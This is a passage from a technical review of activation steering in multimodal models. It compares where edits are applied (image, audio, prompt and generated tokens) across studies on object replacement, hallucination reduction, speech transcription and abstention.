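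The gate in DSAS estimates where a correction is needed. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte instead learn where a written instruction has its effect. They take a response that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and process it with and without that instruction in the prompt. The activations differ most at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic, which fits Vitenko's results with paragraph breaks.

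Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) reproduces this pattern with the edit

h(t) ← h(t) + α·λ(t)·z

λ(t) = max(0, w·h(t) + b)

where training sets the direction z, the weights w and the offset b. One version of the training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those that the instruction produces, at the steered layer and every later one. Another only makes the instructed response more probable. PSR can edit one layer or all of them.

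The table compares PSR with constant-strength steering, both trained the first way. It gives average scores out of 100 for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate), at the level of coherence that a written instruction achieved.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
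| All layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helps considerably when steering a single layer, but the advantage almost disappears when steering every layer. Editing more layers also raises scores much more than varying the strength does. Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers partly redistribute a constant edit, so its effect comes to resemble the uneven pattern that an instruction produces.

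The benefit of PSR at all layers was clearer on AxBench. In Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.783 for constant steering and 0.731 for written instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.053 for constant steering and 1.075 for written instructions. In the smaller model, some of the gain over written instructions came with a loss of relevance to the question.

The second kind of training worked better on instructions about the format of an answer. With PSR at one layer, four models followed 55–66% of the instructions, compared with 11–19% with a constant vector. Neither method's strength was tuned at this stage, and the constant vector may have needed more. Given written instructions, the models followed 62–86%. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as a request for exactly three sections, and a single learned direction can't represent which number the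 user asked for.

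## Can editing image or audio tokens change what a model perceives?

Editing image tokens can change what a model perceives, at least in controlled tests on still images. Researchers have made a model describe a dog instead of a cat, on the same couch with the same pillow, by editing only the image tokens that cover the cat. Success depends heavily on the vision encoder. The evidence for audio is weaker, because most experiments change what a model does with a recording rather than what it perceives in it.

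An edit inside the vision encoder changes the patch vectors before the projector converts them. Encoder attention is bidirectional, so an edit to one patch can spread to all the others in the remaining encoder layers. An edit to an image token inside the language model can affect only that position and later ones. Researchers can also insert learned tokens beside the image's vectors instead of editing those vectors, and the learned tokens then affect other tokens through attention.

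A "dog" vector might simply make the model more likely to write "dog", so a changed answer isn't enough to show that perception changed. The evidence is better when the model describes a different object but the rest of its description still fits the picture.

### Editing every patch inside the encoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-1.5-7B without modifying its language model. They attached a sparse autoencoder to the output of layer 22 of the model's CLIP encoder, just before the projector. The autoencoder converts each patch vector into feature activations. They set one feature's activation to a chosen value α at every patch, left the others unchanged, and decoded each patch's activations back into a vector.

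In one demonstration, the model received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. Increasing a "pencil" feature gave the poem attributes of pencils, and eventually the poem was only about pencils. Negative values suppress a concept. In another example, the model described a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. Lowering the "knife" feature first changed the knives to wooden utensils in the description and then removed them, while the board and strawberries remained.

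For a larger test, Pach and colleagues set α to 100 and had the model name the image in one word. They used CLIP to measure how similar this word was to the 16 images that most activate the steered feature. With the white image, steering raised the average similarity over 1,000 features from 0.212 to 0.259. With 1,000 ordinary photographs and ten features, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263. Random pairs of image and class name average 0.185 and correct pairs average 0.283, so steering raised both averages from about a quarter of the way up that range to more than three-quarters.

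A one-word answer shows that the model perceived the concept, but not whether it still perceives the rest of the scene. Some loss is likely, because the method replaces every patch vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it.

### Replacing an object at its own patches

Kravets and colleagues tested whether an edit can change one object and spare its surroundings. Their method, VISTA, first makes image tokens readable in terms of text features. It starts from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained only on a language model's text activations, and whose features already have labels such as "dog". The vision encoder, the language model and the autoencoder all stay fixed. Training changes only the projector, using the loss

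L = L_answer + average over chosen layers l of ‖SAE(e_l) − e_l‖²

L_answer is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the correct text. The vector e_l is an image token's residual stream at layer l, and SAE(e_l) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The second term is small only if the autoencoder can reconstruct e_l well from text features. Kravets and colleagues apply this term to the first five layers.

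The alignment test took the three most active features for each image at each layer, and another model judged whether any of them corresponded to something visible in the image. With the encoder DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA roughly tripled the share of images with at least one such feature. That share was 0.63 on images like the training photographs and 0.58 on sketches, paintings, clip art and infographics, so the alignment mostly held for other kinds of picture.

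To remove a cat, Kravets and colleagues subtract 10 times the "cat" direction at the image tokens over it. To replace it with a dog, they add 10 times the "dog" direction at those tokens. They make these edits in the first three layers of Gemma or the first two of Llama. They describe doing this at every decoding step, but with an ordinary key-value cache, one edit during prefill should have the same effect.

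Their main test used 100 photographs from COCO, a collection with a labelled box around each object. They chose objects that filled between 2% and 30% of the picture and edited the patches inside the box. A language model then scored each new description:

- 0 if the edit failed. A removal fails if the description still mentions the object, and a replacement fails if the new object is missing or the old one remains.
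- 1 if the edit succeeded but the description gained details that are not in the picture.
- 2 if the edit succeeded and any new details are really in the picture.

The table gives the number of photographs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, followed by the mean score. "Global" edits change every patch, and "local" edits change only the object's patches. The encoder edits use either Pach and colleagues' autoencoder or PatchSAE, which is trained on individual CLIP patches.

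| Method | Removal: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean | Replacement: 2 / 1 / 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder edit, CLIP, global | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| Encoder edit, CLIP, local | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE, CLIP, local | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |
| VISTA, CLIP, local | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| VISTA, I-JEPA, local | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
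| VISTA, DINOv2, local | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 without alignment, local | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |

VISTA with DINOv2 replaced the object in 87 of the 100 photographs, and in 59 of them it added nothing false. It also worked with larger language models. Its mean scores were 1.46 for removal and 1.49 for replacement in Gemma-2-9B, and 1.29 and 1.56 in Llama-3.1-8B.

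The mean score makes global edits look better than they are. Editing every CLIP patch removed the target from 95 descriptions, but 84 of these contained invented details. Editing only the object's patches failed to remove the target far more often, but it produced 24 removals without invented details, compared with 11 for the global edit. Someone who wants the rest of the scene left unchanged would prefer the local edit despite its lower mean score.

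Kravets and colleagues conclude that steering image tokens inside the language model gives better control than steering the encoder. Their results don't establish this, because the best-performing method also uses a different encoder. With CLIP, VISTA's means of 0.40 and 0.18 are lower than those of the local encoder edits. A fairer test would compare VISTA with edits made inside DINOv2.

The failure without alignment also has more than one possible explanation. In Gemma models with an ordinary projector, text features describe image tokens well only in the last layers, but these edits act in the first few. The edit may also have been too weak for the long image vectors that ordinary projectors produce, since Kravets and colleagues used the same procedure with and without alignment. Special training isn't always necessary. Xing and colleagues took emotion vectors from stories, and these worked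 on ordinary image tokens at a strength scaled to the activations.

### Why removal invents a substitute

After VISTA removed the cat from a picture of a cat on a couch, the model described a person on the couch, in a white shirt and a red scarf. After it removed the bird from a picture of a bird on a branch, the model described a fish hanging from a tree. Subtracting the "cat" direction leaves altered vectors at those positions instead of replacing the cat with couch. The language model still has to describe something there, so it names an object that suits the scene.

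This would explain why nearly half of the removals gained false details, compared with 28 of the replacements, which give the model definite content to describe. Pach and colleagues' edit, which turned knives into wooden utensils, may be a milder case of the same effect.

VISTA can also add properties that have no fixed appearance. When it added "danger" at the patches over a dog, the model's answer about whether the dog was safe to approach changed from yes to no. Adding "sadness" and "sleeping" had similar effects with images of other dogs. Each result is a single example, and each question was about the steered property itself, so these results don't rule out that steering just pushed the model towards the opposite answer.

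To test that alternative for objects, Kravets and colleagues applied the same edit, minus "cat" plus "dog", at different token positions. Only the edit at the image tokens replaced the cat and kept the scene, with the model describing a dog sitting on the couch with the pillow. When they edited the text tokens instead, the model described a dog playing in grass with a cat beside it if the picture was present, and a dog running in a park if there was no picture.

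This comparison used a single image and did not search for the best steering strength at the text tokens. Its result agrees with a larger test by Lee and colleagues, in which a "cat" direction worked when applied to the image tokens covering a dog but never when applied to the question's tokens. That test also had limits, but together the two results make it unlikely that these edits work only by making a word more probable.

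### Why the choice of encoder matters

A local edit can work only if the information about an object is at that object's patches. The gap in localisation with Gemma-2-2B (92.7% for DINOv2, 20.1% for CLIP) therefore matters for steering. CLIP's training on whole images and captions does little to keep each object's information at its own patches, whereas DINOv2's training also rewards detail at individual patches.

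In Kravets and colleagues' examples with CLIP, the model often gave exactly the same description before and after a local edit. Editing all the CLIP tokens changed the output, but not as intended. An attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a person in a blue jacket by a fence.

An edit can work poorly even when the strongest token is well localised. With Gemma-2-9B, the localisation figure for CLIP rises to 64.2%, yet VISTA's means were only 0.36 for removal and 0.62 for replacement. The localisation measure tracks one token per concept, so the remaining evidence for a cat may lie on other patches that a local edit doesn't change. Anyone planning to steer part of a screenshot should therefore test the edit in that model, as well as checking where its features are active.

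### Learned tokens beside the image

Sometimes the aim is to change which part of the image the model relies on, rather than to change an object. For *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built images in which visual cues point to different objects. The left half might show one object and the right half another, or a foreground picture might partly cover a background one. The model chose one of 16 labels, and the researchers counted how often its choice matched the target cue.

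Written prompts optimised by automatic search worked almost perfectly when the competing cues were left and right or top and bottom, and nearly as well when they were an object and text printed over it. They worked poorly for other cues. Including five worked examples in the prompt hardly helped with any cue, and sometimes strengthened the same bias regardless of which cue the examples were meant to favour.

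Gavrikov and colleagues then trained 32 vectors, called steering tokens, for each target cue and appended them to the image patches inside the frozen encoder. Patches and steering tokens attend to each other in every encoder layer. The projector merges every four steering tokens into one, so the language model receives eight, four directly before the image tokens and four directly after. The image tokens can attend to the first four, and the last four can attend to the image and pass information on to the question.

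For a target option t and the set S of options that appear in the image, training minimises

L = −log p(t) − λ log(sum of p(c) over all c in S)

The first term favours the target, and the second penalises the model for choosing objects that aren't in the image. Training used 16 kinds of object and testing used 16 others, so the tokens had to learn a cue rather than particular objects.

The table gives the percentage of valid answers that matched the target cue. Low frequencies carry an image's coarse shapes and high frequencies carry its fine detail. In the colour images, each colour channel shows a different object. In the amplitude images, one picture supplies the strength of each wave pattern and another supplies the phases, which determine where the patterns line up.

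| Target cue | InternVL3.5-8B: default | Prompt | Tokens | Qwen3.5-9B: default | Prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 54.4 | 54.6 | 98.3 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
| Background | 45.6 | 58.7 | 96.9 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Low frequencies | 60.4 | 67.5 | 98.8 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| High frequencies | 39.6 | 47.9 | 98.7 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Red | 30.0 | 28.4 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 33.0 | 44.7 |
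| Green | 55.3 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 |
| Blue | 14.7 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Amplitude | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Steering tokens largely solved the foreground, background and frequency cases, but failed on amplitude and mostly failed on red and blue. In InternVL3.5-8B, the colour scores could reach 90–93%, but 12–28% of answers then named an object that was not in the image. The table shows the results after the researchers raised λ to prevent this.

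The failures tend to occur on cues that the models retain less information about. Gavrikov and colleagues trained linear classifiers at every layer to identify the objects. Accuracy peaked at up to 86% for foreground and background, 72% for the frequency images, 62% for amplitude and phase, and only 49% for colour. They suspect that the encoder's first step mixes colour with brightness and shape in a way that later layers can't easily undo. Amplitude may carry too little of an object's form, since human observers chose the amplitude object only 2.6% of the time.

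These tokens act in both the encoder and the language model, so the results don't show which contribution matters more. Unlike VISTA, they change which of two objects the model reports when both are in the image.

### A soft token just before the image

Wei, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Say What You Know*, use a learned edit at one position, the token immediately before the image or video. Their method, Probe-Gated Steering, relies on the observation that a model's activations can contain a better judgement than its answer. They train a linear classifier, the probe, on the vector at the position that determines the answer. Software then intervenes only if the probe and the answer disagree:

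g = 1 if z and s have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

ρ = g · |σ(s) − σ(z)|

e ← e + α·ρ·u

Here z is the model's own score for "yes" over "no", s is the probe's score, and σ converts each score to a probability. The vector e is the input embedding of the token before the image, α is a learned scale, and a small network computes u from the answer-position vector and the image tokens. For a clip of a staged sword performance, the probe gave a 0.72 probability of an abnormal event and the model gave about 0.07, so ρ was 0.65. The model correctly answered "normal", and the edit did not change its answer.

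If the network were trained only on cases where the probe and the model give opposite answers, it could follow the probe perfectly by reversing every answer, without using the image. Wei and colleagues therefore also train it on cases where the two agree, forcing an edit and requiring the answer to stay the same. In a test that forced edits on such cases, the added training raised the share of unchanged answers from 83.6% to 91.5%.

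The method improved Qwen3.5-9B's detection of abnormal events on three video datasets, with the videos processed four frames at a time. On surveillance footage from UCF-Crime, AUC (the chance that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one) rose from 77.1% to 87.9%. On synthetic scenes from UBnormal, AUC rose from 72.9% to 78.4%. On films and online videos from XD-Violence, average precision rose from 72.9% to 85.4%.

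The gated edit, which steers only selected inputs, reversed 1.5–3.3% of originally correct answers across three tasks. Applying the edit to every input reversed 17–19%, and ordinary low-rank fine-tuning reversed 9–13%. But on XD-Violence, when the probe was wrong and the model was right, the edit preserved the correct answer only about a quarter of the time.

The edit seems to change how the model interprets an image more than which objects it recognises. In one clip, a person examines a shoebox containing a bottle, stones and a clock. The unsteered model took the contents for a bomb, while the steered model described routine handling of the same objects. The probe's results also suggest that the model already had most of the relevant information. On a test of hateful memes, the probe alone scored 74.0 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Steering raised the model's score from 63.6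 to 74.9.

Wei and colleagues don't compare this position with others. A token before the image can influence every image token through attention, but the question and answer tokens can also attend to it directly. We therefore can't conclude from the gains that editing before the image is better than editing after it. There seems to be no comparison of token positions for steering video models more generally.

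### Speech and other sounds

Steering a speech encoder can make a model less likely to detect speech that isn't there. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the encoder layers of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Steering the autoencoders' features cut false detections of speech by 70% and barely affected the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words relative to the length of the correct transcript.

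As with images, the effect of steering audio depends on the encoder layer. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) steered each of 32 encoder layers in turn, at four strengths. The effects were weak in the first 15 layers and largest from layer 21 onwards. *SALSA* (2026), which learns steering vectors for speech recognition, also worked better in the higher encoder layers.

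*SALSA* also compared steering the encoder with steering the language model in Qwen2-Audio-7B. Steering the encoder worked substantially better at almost every training set size, while steering the language model was only modestly better than no steering. Steering both was no better than steering the encoder alone, and fell behind it as the training data grew. Correcting the sound representation early probably helps with unfamiliar speech because the language model can't recover distinctions that the encoder has lost.

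Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, compared token positions inside the language model. To build a "transcribe" vector, they paired the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions for other tasks, such as summarising, then subtracted the other-task activations from the transcription activations at the last prompt token. They then gave recordings with no written instruction to Qwen2-Audio and added the vector at one layer.

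| Steered positions | Word error rate, LibriSpeech | Character error rate, CommonVoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9 | 159.7 |
| Text and generated tokens | 14.90 | 48.8 |
| Text, generated and audio tokens | 8.35 | 39.5 |

LibriSpeech contains English speech, and the CommonVoice data was a mix of five languages. The unsteered rates exceed 100% because extra words and characters in the transcript count as errors. Steering with a random vector of the same length also left both rates far above 100%. Including the audio tokens cut the word error rate by 44%, and Baroudi and colleagues saw a similar trend in a second model, Phi-4-Multimodal.

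The transcripts show that most of the speech content survived steering the audio tokens, though the researchers had feared it would be blurred. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering a whole written prompt made models neglect the request. A transcription vector may interfere less because it supplies the missing instruction instead of adding an unrelated subject.

The comparison leaves the value of audio positions uncertain. Baroudi and colleagues selected a layer and strength before comparing the positions, so the text-only version made fewer edits at the same strength. A stronger text-only edit might have worked as well. They also didn't steer the audio tokens alone. Most importantly, the vector represents a task, so its success shows that audio tokens can carry an instruction but doesn't show that the edit changed how the model perceived the audio.

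When steered without a written instruction, the model often transcribed a recording correctly and then invented a continuation, and it sometimes wrote Russian or Arabic in Latin letters. Combining steering with a written instruction prevented the invented continuations and reduced the LibriSpeech error rate to 3.75%, compared with 4.18% for the instruction alone.

Steering can also help a model make better use of a recording without editing its audio tokens. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) ran each question once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. They took the difference between the two runs' vectors at the final prompt position, combined it across selected layers, and added the result to that position's vector at the last layer. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy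 rose from 49.20% to 57.25%.

The layers were chosen by finding the 20 attention heads whose attention to the audio best predicted whether answers were right or wrong. Layers chosen from random heads gained only 2.2 percentage points. The edit comes after all the model's attention layers, so it can't change how the model processes the sound, but it increases the influence the sound has already had on the answer.

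Steering can also redirect attention within a recording. In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) joined three sounds, such as a dog, a frog and a person speaking French, and built a steering vector from a request to locate one of them. They measured where the vector most increased attention to the audio tokens and took that as the sound's location. On 500 such recordings, the predicted interval covered 60.9% of the true one in Qwen2-Audio and 68.7% in Audio Flamingo 3. Asking the models directly gave 31.8% and 46.8%, and random guessing gave 27.7%.

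Both the steered method and the direct question used the sound's true length, so they only had to locate the sound. Lin and Lee write that they add the vector at each generation step, but they measure attention from the text tokens in a pass over the prompt, so it's not entirely clear which positions they steered. The result shows that steering changes where the model attends, but not whether the model then describes the sound more accurately.

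In models that produce speech, generated positions can also contain audio tokens. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) subtracts an accent vector only at the generated tokens, leaving the reference recording in the prompt unedited. This changes the model's accent without changing its representation of the reference speaker.

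## When a model misdescribes an image, which positions correct it best?

The best positions to steer seem to depend on the length of the answer. When the answer is a single word or letter, steering only the prompt tokens can be enough, because the answer is already determined by the end of prefill. In the one comparison that tuned the strength for each position, the best vectors for spatial questions worked better on the words of the question than on the image tokens. For long captions, the most promising methods keep steering as the model generates text, and one of them improves results by concentrating on words that depend on the image. This pattern comes from separate studies, none of which compared image tokens, prompt text and generated tokens on the same model.

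Three benchmarks recur in this work. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. CHAIR compares the objects named in a free caption with labels for the photograph, and its main score is the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object. AMBER measures the percentage of descriptions that contain a hallucination. It also measures coverage, which is the percentage of the picture's labelled objects that the description mentions. Coverage matters because a model can avoid mistakes by mentioning fewer objects.

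### Steering the words that depend on the image

Few words in a caption depend much on the picture. Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS), the method in *Steer Where It Matters*, measures this dependence by teacher forcing the model's own answer, with and without the image:

Δ(t) = log p(token t, with the image) − log p(token t, without the image)

If the image raises the probability of "frisbee" from 0.02 to 0.60, Δ is 3.4. If it raises the probability of "the" from 0.90 to 0.92, Δ is 0.02. Δ was near zero for most tokens in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the most sensitive 5% of LLaVA's tokens, the image changed the probability by a factor of about 10 or more.

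Many earlier methods build a steering vector by averaging, over every token, the difference between activations with and without the image. If only a fraction q of the tokens carry a useful shift v* and the rest carry only noise, the average is q·v*, which for q = 0.05 is a twentieth of the right length. Multiplying it by 20 restores the length but also magnifies the noise, making the mean squared error about 1/q, or 20, times that of an average over the useful tokens alone. Under these assumptions, more examples would fix the problem because the direction is correct and the noise averages out. But if the other tokens have consistent differences of their own, more examples would not remove them.

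TLVS instead compares the 5% of tokens most sensitive to the image with the 5% least sensitive. For each example, it scales the tokens' activations to length one, averages each group, and subtracts the least sensitive group's average from the most sensitive group's. Each layer's steering vector is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. This vector may partly separate nouns from words like "the" and "of", since the two groups probably contain different kinds of words. A second step trains the vectors on answers in which people had corrected hallucinations, and penalizes large changes to the model's predictions or the original vectors.

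When the model writes a new answer, the strength varies from token to token. At each step, software runs the model with and without the image and computes V(t), the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. V(t) is zero if the image makes no difference and grows as the distributions move apart. With the published settings, the strength is

λ(t) = 1.5 · σ((V(t) − 0.091) / 0.293 − 2.25)

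where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An average token, with V = 0.091, gets a strength of 0.14, while a token with V = 1.5 gets 1.39. A further cap lowers the strength where the model is confident about its next word.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes. The hallucination and coverage figures come from AMBER, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | LLaVA: POPE | Hallucination | Coverage | Qwen: POPE | Hallucination | Coverage |
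|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.1 | 36.4 | 50.3 | 86.9 | 29.0 | 51.6 |
| Untrained vector, fixed strength | 86.8 | 35.9 | 45.4 | 86.8 | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength | 88.7 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 87.0 | 20.0 | 48.9 |
| Trained vector, varying strength | 89.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 51.2 |

In LLaVA, varying the steering strength lowered the hallucination rate by 8.4 points, slightly more than the 7.8 points from training the vector. It also restored normal coverage, whereas at a fixed strength the model had made fewer mistakes partly by mentioning fewer things. This recovery is good evidence that the choice of which generated tokens to steer matters, although the two versions may also differ in the total amount of steering.

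CHAIR scores improved similarly. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 46.0% to 31.2% in LLaVA and from 24.0% to 12.0% in Qwen. LLaVA also named more of the objects that were present, while Qwen named slightly fewer (83.9%, down from 86.7%).

TLVS applies more strength when the model names an absent object than when it names a real one, and more for either than for other words. A model can name an absent object without having ignored the image. V(t) compares the probabilities of all possible next words, so it can be high when the image has greatly changed those probabilities but the model still picks the wrong object.

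Running the model twice raises the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds. The steering may also be one token late, as with Eshraghi and colleagues' entropy rules, because there seems to be no third pass to rerun the current token at the right strength.

Attention patterns are separate evidence that a model needs the image mainly at certain moments. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) had four models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. Attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the problem peaked when it gave the number. Between the two tasks, attention returned to the instruction. Reversing the order of the tasks also reversed the pattern.

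High attention to an image doesn't prove that a model uses it, so Gupta and colleagues also blocked that attention. Because information from the image can also reach the answer through other tokens, they blocked attention to the image from every later position. Blocking at the attention peaks badly disrupted the answers. Models guessed something likely, took content from the text instead, or answered that the image showed nothing relevant, though stronger models could recover later in the response.

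The opposite intervention multiplies the attention weights on one input by β and rescales all the weights to sum to one. If the input originally has a share a of the attention, its new share is

βa / (1 − a + βa)

With β = 3, a share of 0.10 grows to 0.25 and a share of 0.40 grows to 0.67. Boosting the relevant input at the right moments improved performance on tasks that combine images and text. This method changes attention rather than adding a steering vector, but its results support the idea behind TLVS that timing matters when a long answer draws on an image only occasionally.

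### When relying more on the image makes things worse

TLVS and attention boosting are both meant to make a model use the image more. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) found that this can increase hallucinations, depending on the model and on what the image is competing with.

The researchers built two vectors. The first covers conflicts between the image and the model's general knowledge, such as a picture of a blue banana, and comes from 51 generated images. The second covers conflicts between the image and the prompt's text, and comes from 110 examples in which the text names something other than what the picture shows. For each example, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer that fits the image than the competing answer. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts this gap from the activation just before the answer. The formula's weights are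 the vector, so adding it pushes the model towards the image and subtracting it pushes the model away.

Their method, Context-Preference Activation Steering, adds both vectors to the MLP outputs in layers 11–14, at the last prompt token during prefill and then at every generated token. Each vector has its own strength, which can be positive or negative. For some captions, the strengths also rise at points where the model tended to hallucinate in a calibration set. The table gives the strengths Wu and colleagues chose for captions and for yes-or-no questions.

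| Model | Image over knowledge: captions | Yes/no | Image over text: captions | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −2 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Shikra | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Qwen-VL | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| InstructBLIP | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Steering at the same strength can reduce errors in one model and increase them in another. With only the second vector, a strength of +1 cut the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 57.6% to 36.6%. In Qwen-VL it raised the share from 50.8% to 53.8%, while a strength of −1 lowered it to 41.0%. The two vectors were also almost perpendicular in all four models, so "relying on the image" is not a single direction.

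In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, one of the two signs also flips between captions and yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a yes-or-no question names the object to look for, while a caption request does not. Position may also contribute, since only the edit at the last prompt token can affect a one-word answer, while a caption also depends on the edits at all the generated tokens. Either way, a setting that works for yes-or-no questions could make the same model's captions worse.

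With both vectors at their chosen strengths, the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image fell from 57.6% to 35.8% in LLaVA, from 61.0% to 44.0% in Shikra, from 50.8% to 38.0% in Qwen-VL and from 52.6% to 36.0% in InstructBLIP. The gains on POPE were mostly small, at 1.4, 1.4, 0.2 and 8.3 points respectively. The method added no measurable time per token.

Caption length may explain some of the improvement, at least in Qwen-VL. When Wu and colleagues scored only the first 64 tokens of each caption, steering still lowered LLaVA's error rate from 43.4% to 30.8%, but it lowered Qwen-VL's only from 30.4% to 28.4%. Steering therefore either shortened Qwen-VL's captions or helped mainly in their later parts. It also reduced coverage on AMBER by 1 to 3 points in each of the four models, so avoiding some of the mistakes also meant leaving out real objects.

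Wu and colleagues also found a flaw in CHAIR's second score, the percentage of object mentions that are false. A caption that mentions five objects, one of which isn't in the image, scores 20%. If the model then repeats the name of a real object 20 times, the score improves to 4% even though the caption is much worse. Two earlier methods that increase attention to the image produced such repetitive captions. Signed steering mostly kept repetition near its normal level.

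Whether these edits worked depended on the layer. In LLaVA, strong edits in layers 1–9 caused runaway repetition, and edits from layer 16 upward had almost no effect. Comparing token positions in either range would therefore have found no good position.

### Image tokens or the words of the question?

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closest to a fair comparison of positions. They took their steering vectors from the text-only language models on which the multimodal models were built. For spatial relations, they collected 20 sentences such as "The cat is on the table", averaged the activations at words like "on" and "under", and subtracted the average at other words in the same sentences.

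They added the vector to the prompt's text tokens, to the image tokens or to both, and never steered the output. For each option, they searched for the best layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested those settings on 150 others from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual understanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steered positions | Spatial: PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B | Counting: PaliGemma2-3B | PaliGemma2-10B | Idefics3-8B |
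|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Text | 83.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Image | 78.7 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| Both | 81.3 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, came from steering text tokens alone in PaliGemma2-3B and from steering both text and image tokens in Idefics3. On spatial questions, steering text tokens worked better than steering image tokens in all three models, by five to seven questions out of 150. On counting, steering image tokens did better by only one to three questions, too few to mean much.

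The advantage of steering text tokens also depended on the kind of vector. Gan and colleagues built two other kinds, one from sparse-autoencoder features and one from a linear classifier. With these, steering text tokens worked better than steering image tokens in only three of six spatial comparisons, and the gains were usually smaller.

The comparison may also understate how well steering image tokens works. The researchers searched the same range of strengths for image and text tokens, up to 1.0 for difference-of-means vectors. Image activations often have much larger norms than text activations, so steering them effectively might require a higher strength. One spatial search in PaliGemma2-3B selected the lowest layer and highest strength tested, which suggests that better settings could lie outside the range.

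PaliGemma2 is also an exception to the rule that an edit can't affect earlier positions. Its image and question tokens attend to each other, so an edit to the question can change the image tokens in higher layers. Editing text tokens still worked better in Idefics3, which uses the ordinary causal mask, so two-way attention can't be the whole explanation.

These results are compatible with the finding that an edit must act on image tokens to turn a dog into a cat, because the aims differ. Replacing an object requires new visual content, whereas the image tokens may already contain the information needed to answer a spatial question. If so, strengthening the concept of spatial relations in the question could help the model find that information. Gan and colleagues' own demonstration fits this account. They added a "red" vector to the image tokens of a plain yellow-orange image, and PaliGemma2-10B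 identified the image as orange and then, with a stronger edit, as red.

The vectors also helped on five other datasets, with no further tuning of layer or strength. Difference-of-means vectors raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the written instruction that had worked best out of 30. The largest gain was in counting simple shapes, where Idefics3 went from 59.8% to 94.0%. However, for each dataset, the researchers used 25 or 50 examples to choose again whether to steer text tokens, image tokens or both. The average therefore shows that the vectors transfer across datasets, but not that the same choice of positions works for all of them.

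### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid a false statement about an image by declining to answer. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards declining when the image, the question and the available options don't support an answer. Their main tests use LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B.

The steering vector is built from two groups of sparse-autoencoder features. Features in the first group are more active at the final prompt token when the model correctly chooses "unanswerable", and those in the second are more active there when it correctly gives an answer. The vector is the sum of the directions of the top three features in the first group, minus the directions of the top three in the second. It is added at every prompt position during prefill, including the image tokens, but not at generated tokens.

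A gate reduces the edit on questions that look answerable. If u is the average activity of the "unanswerable" features at the final prompt token, then

g = σ((u − τ) / T)

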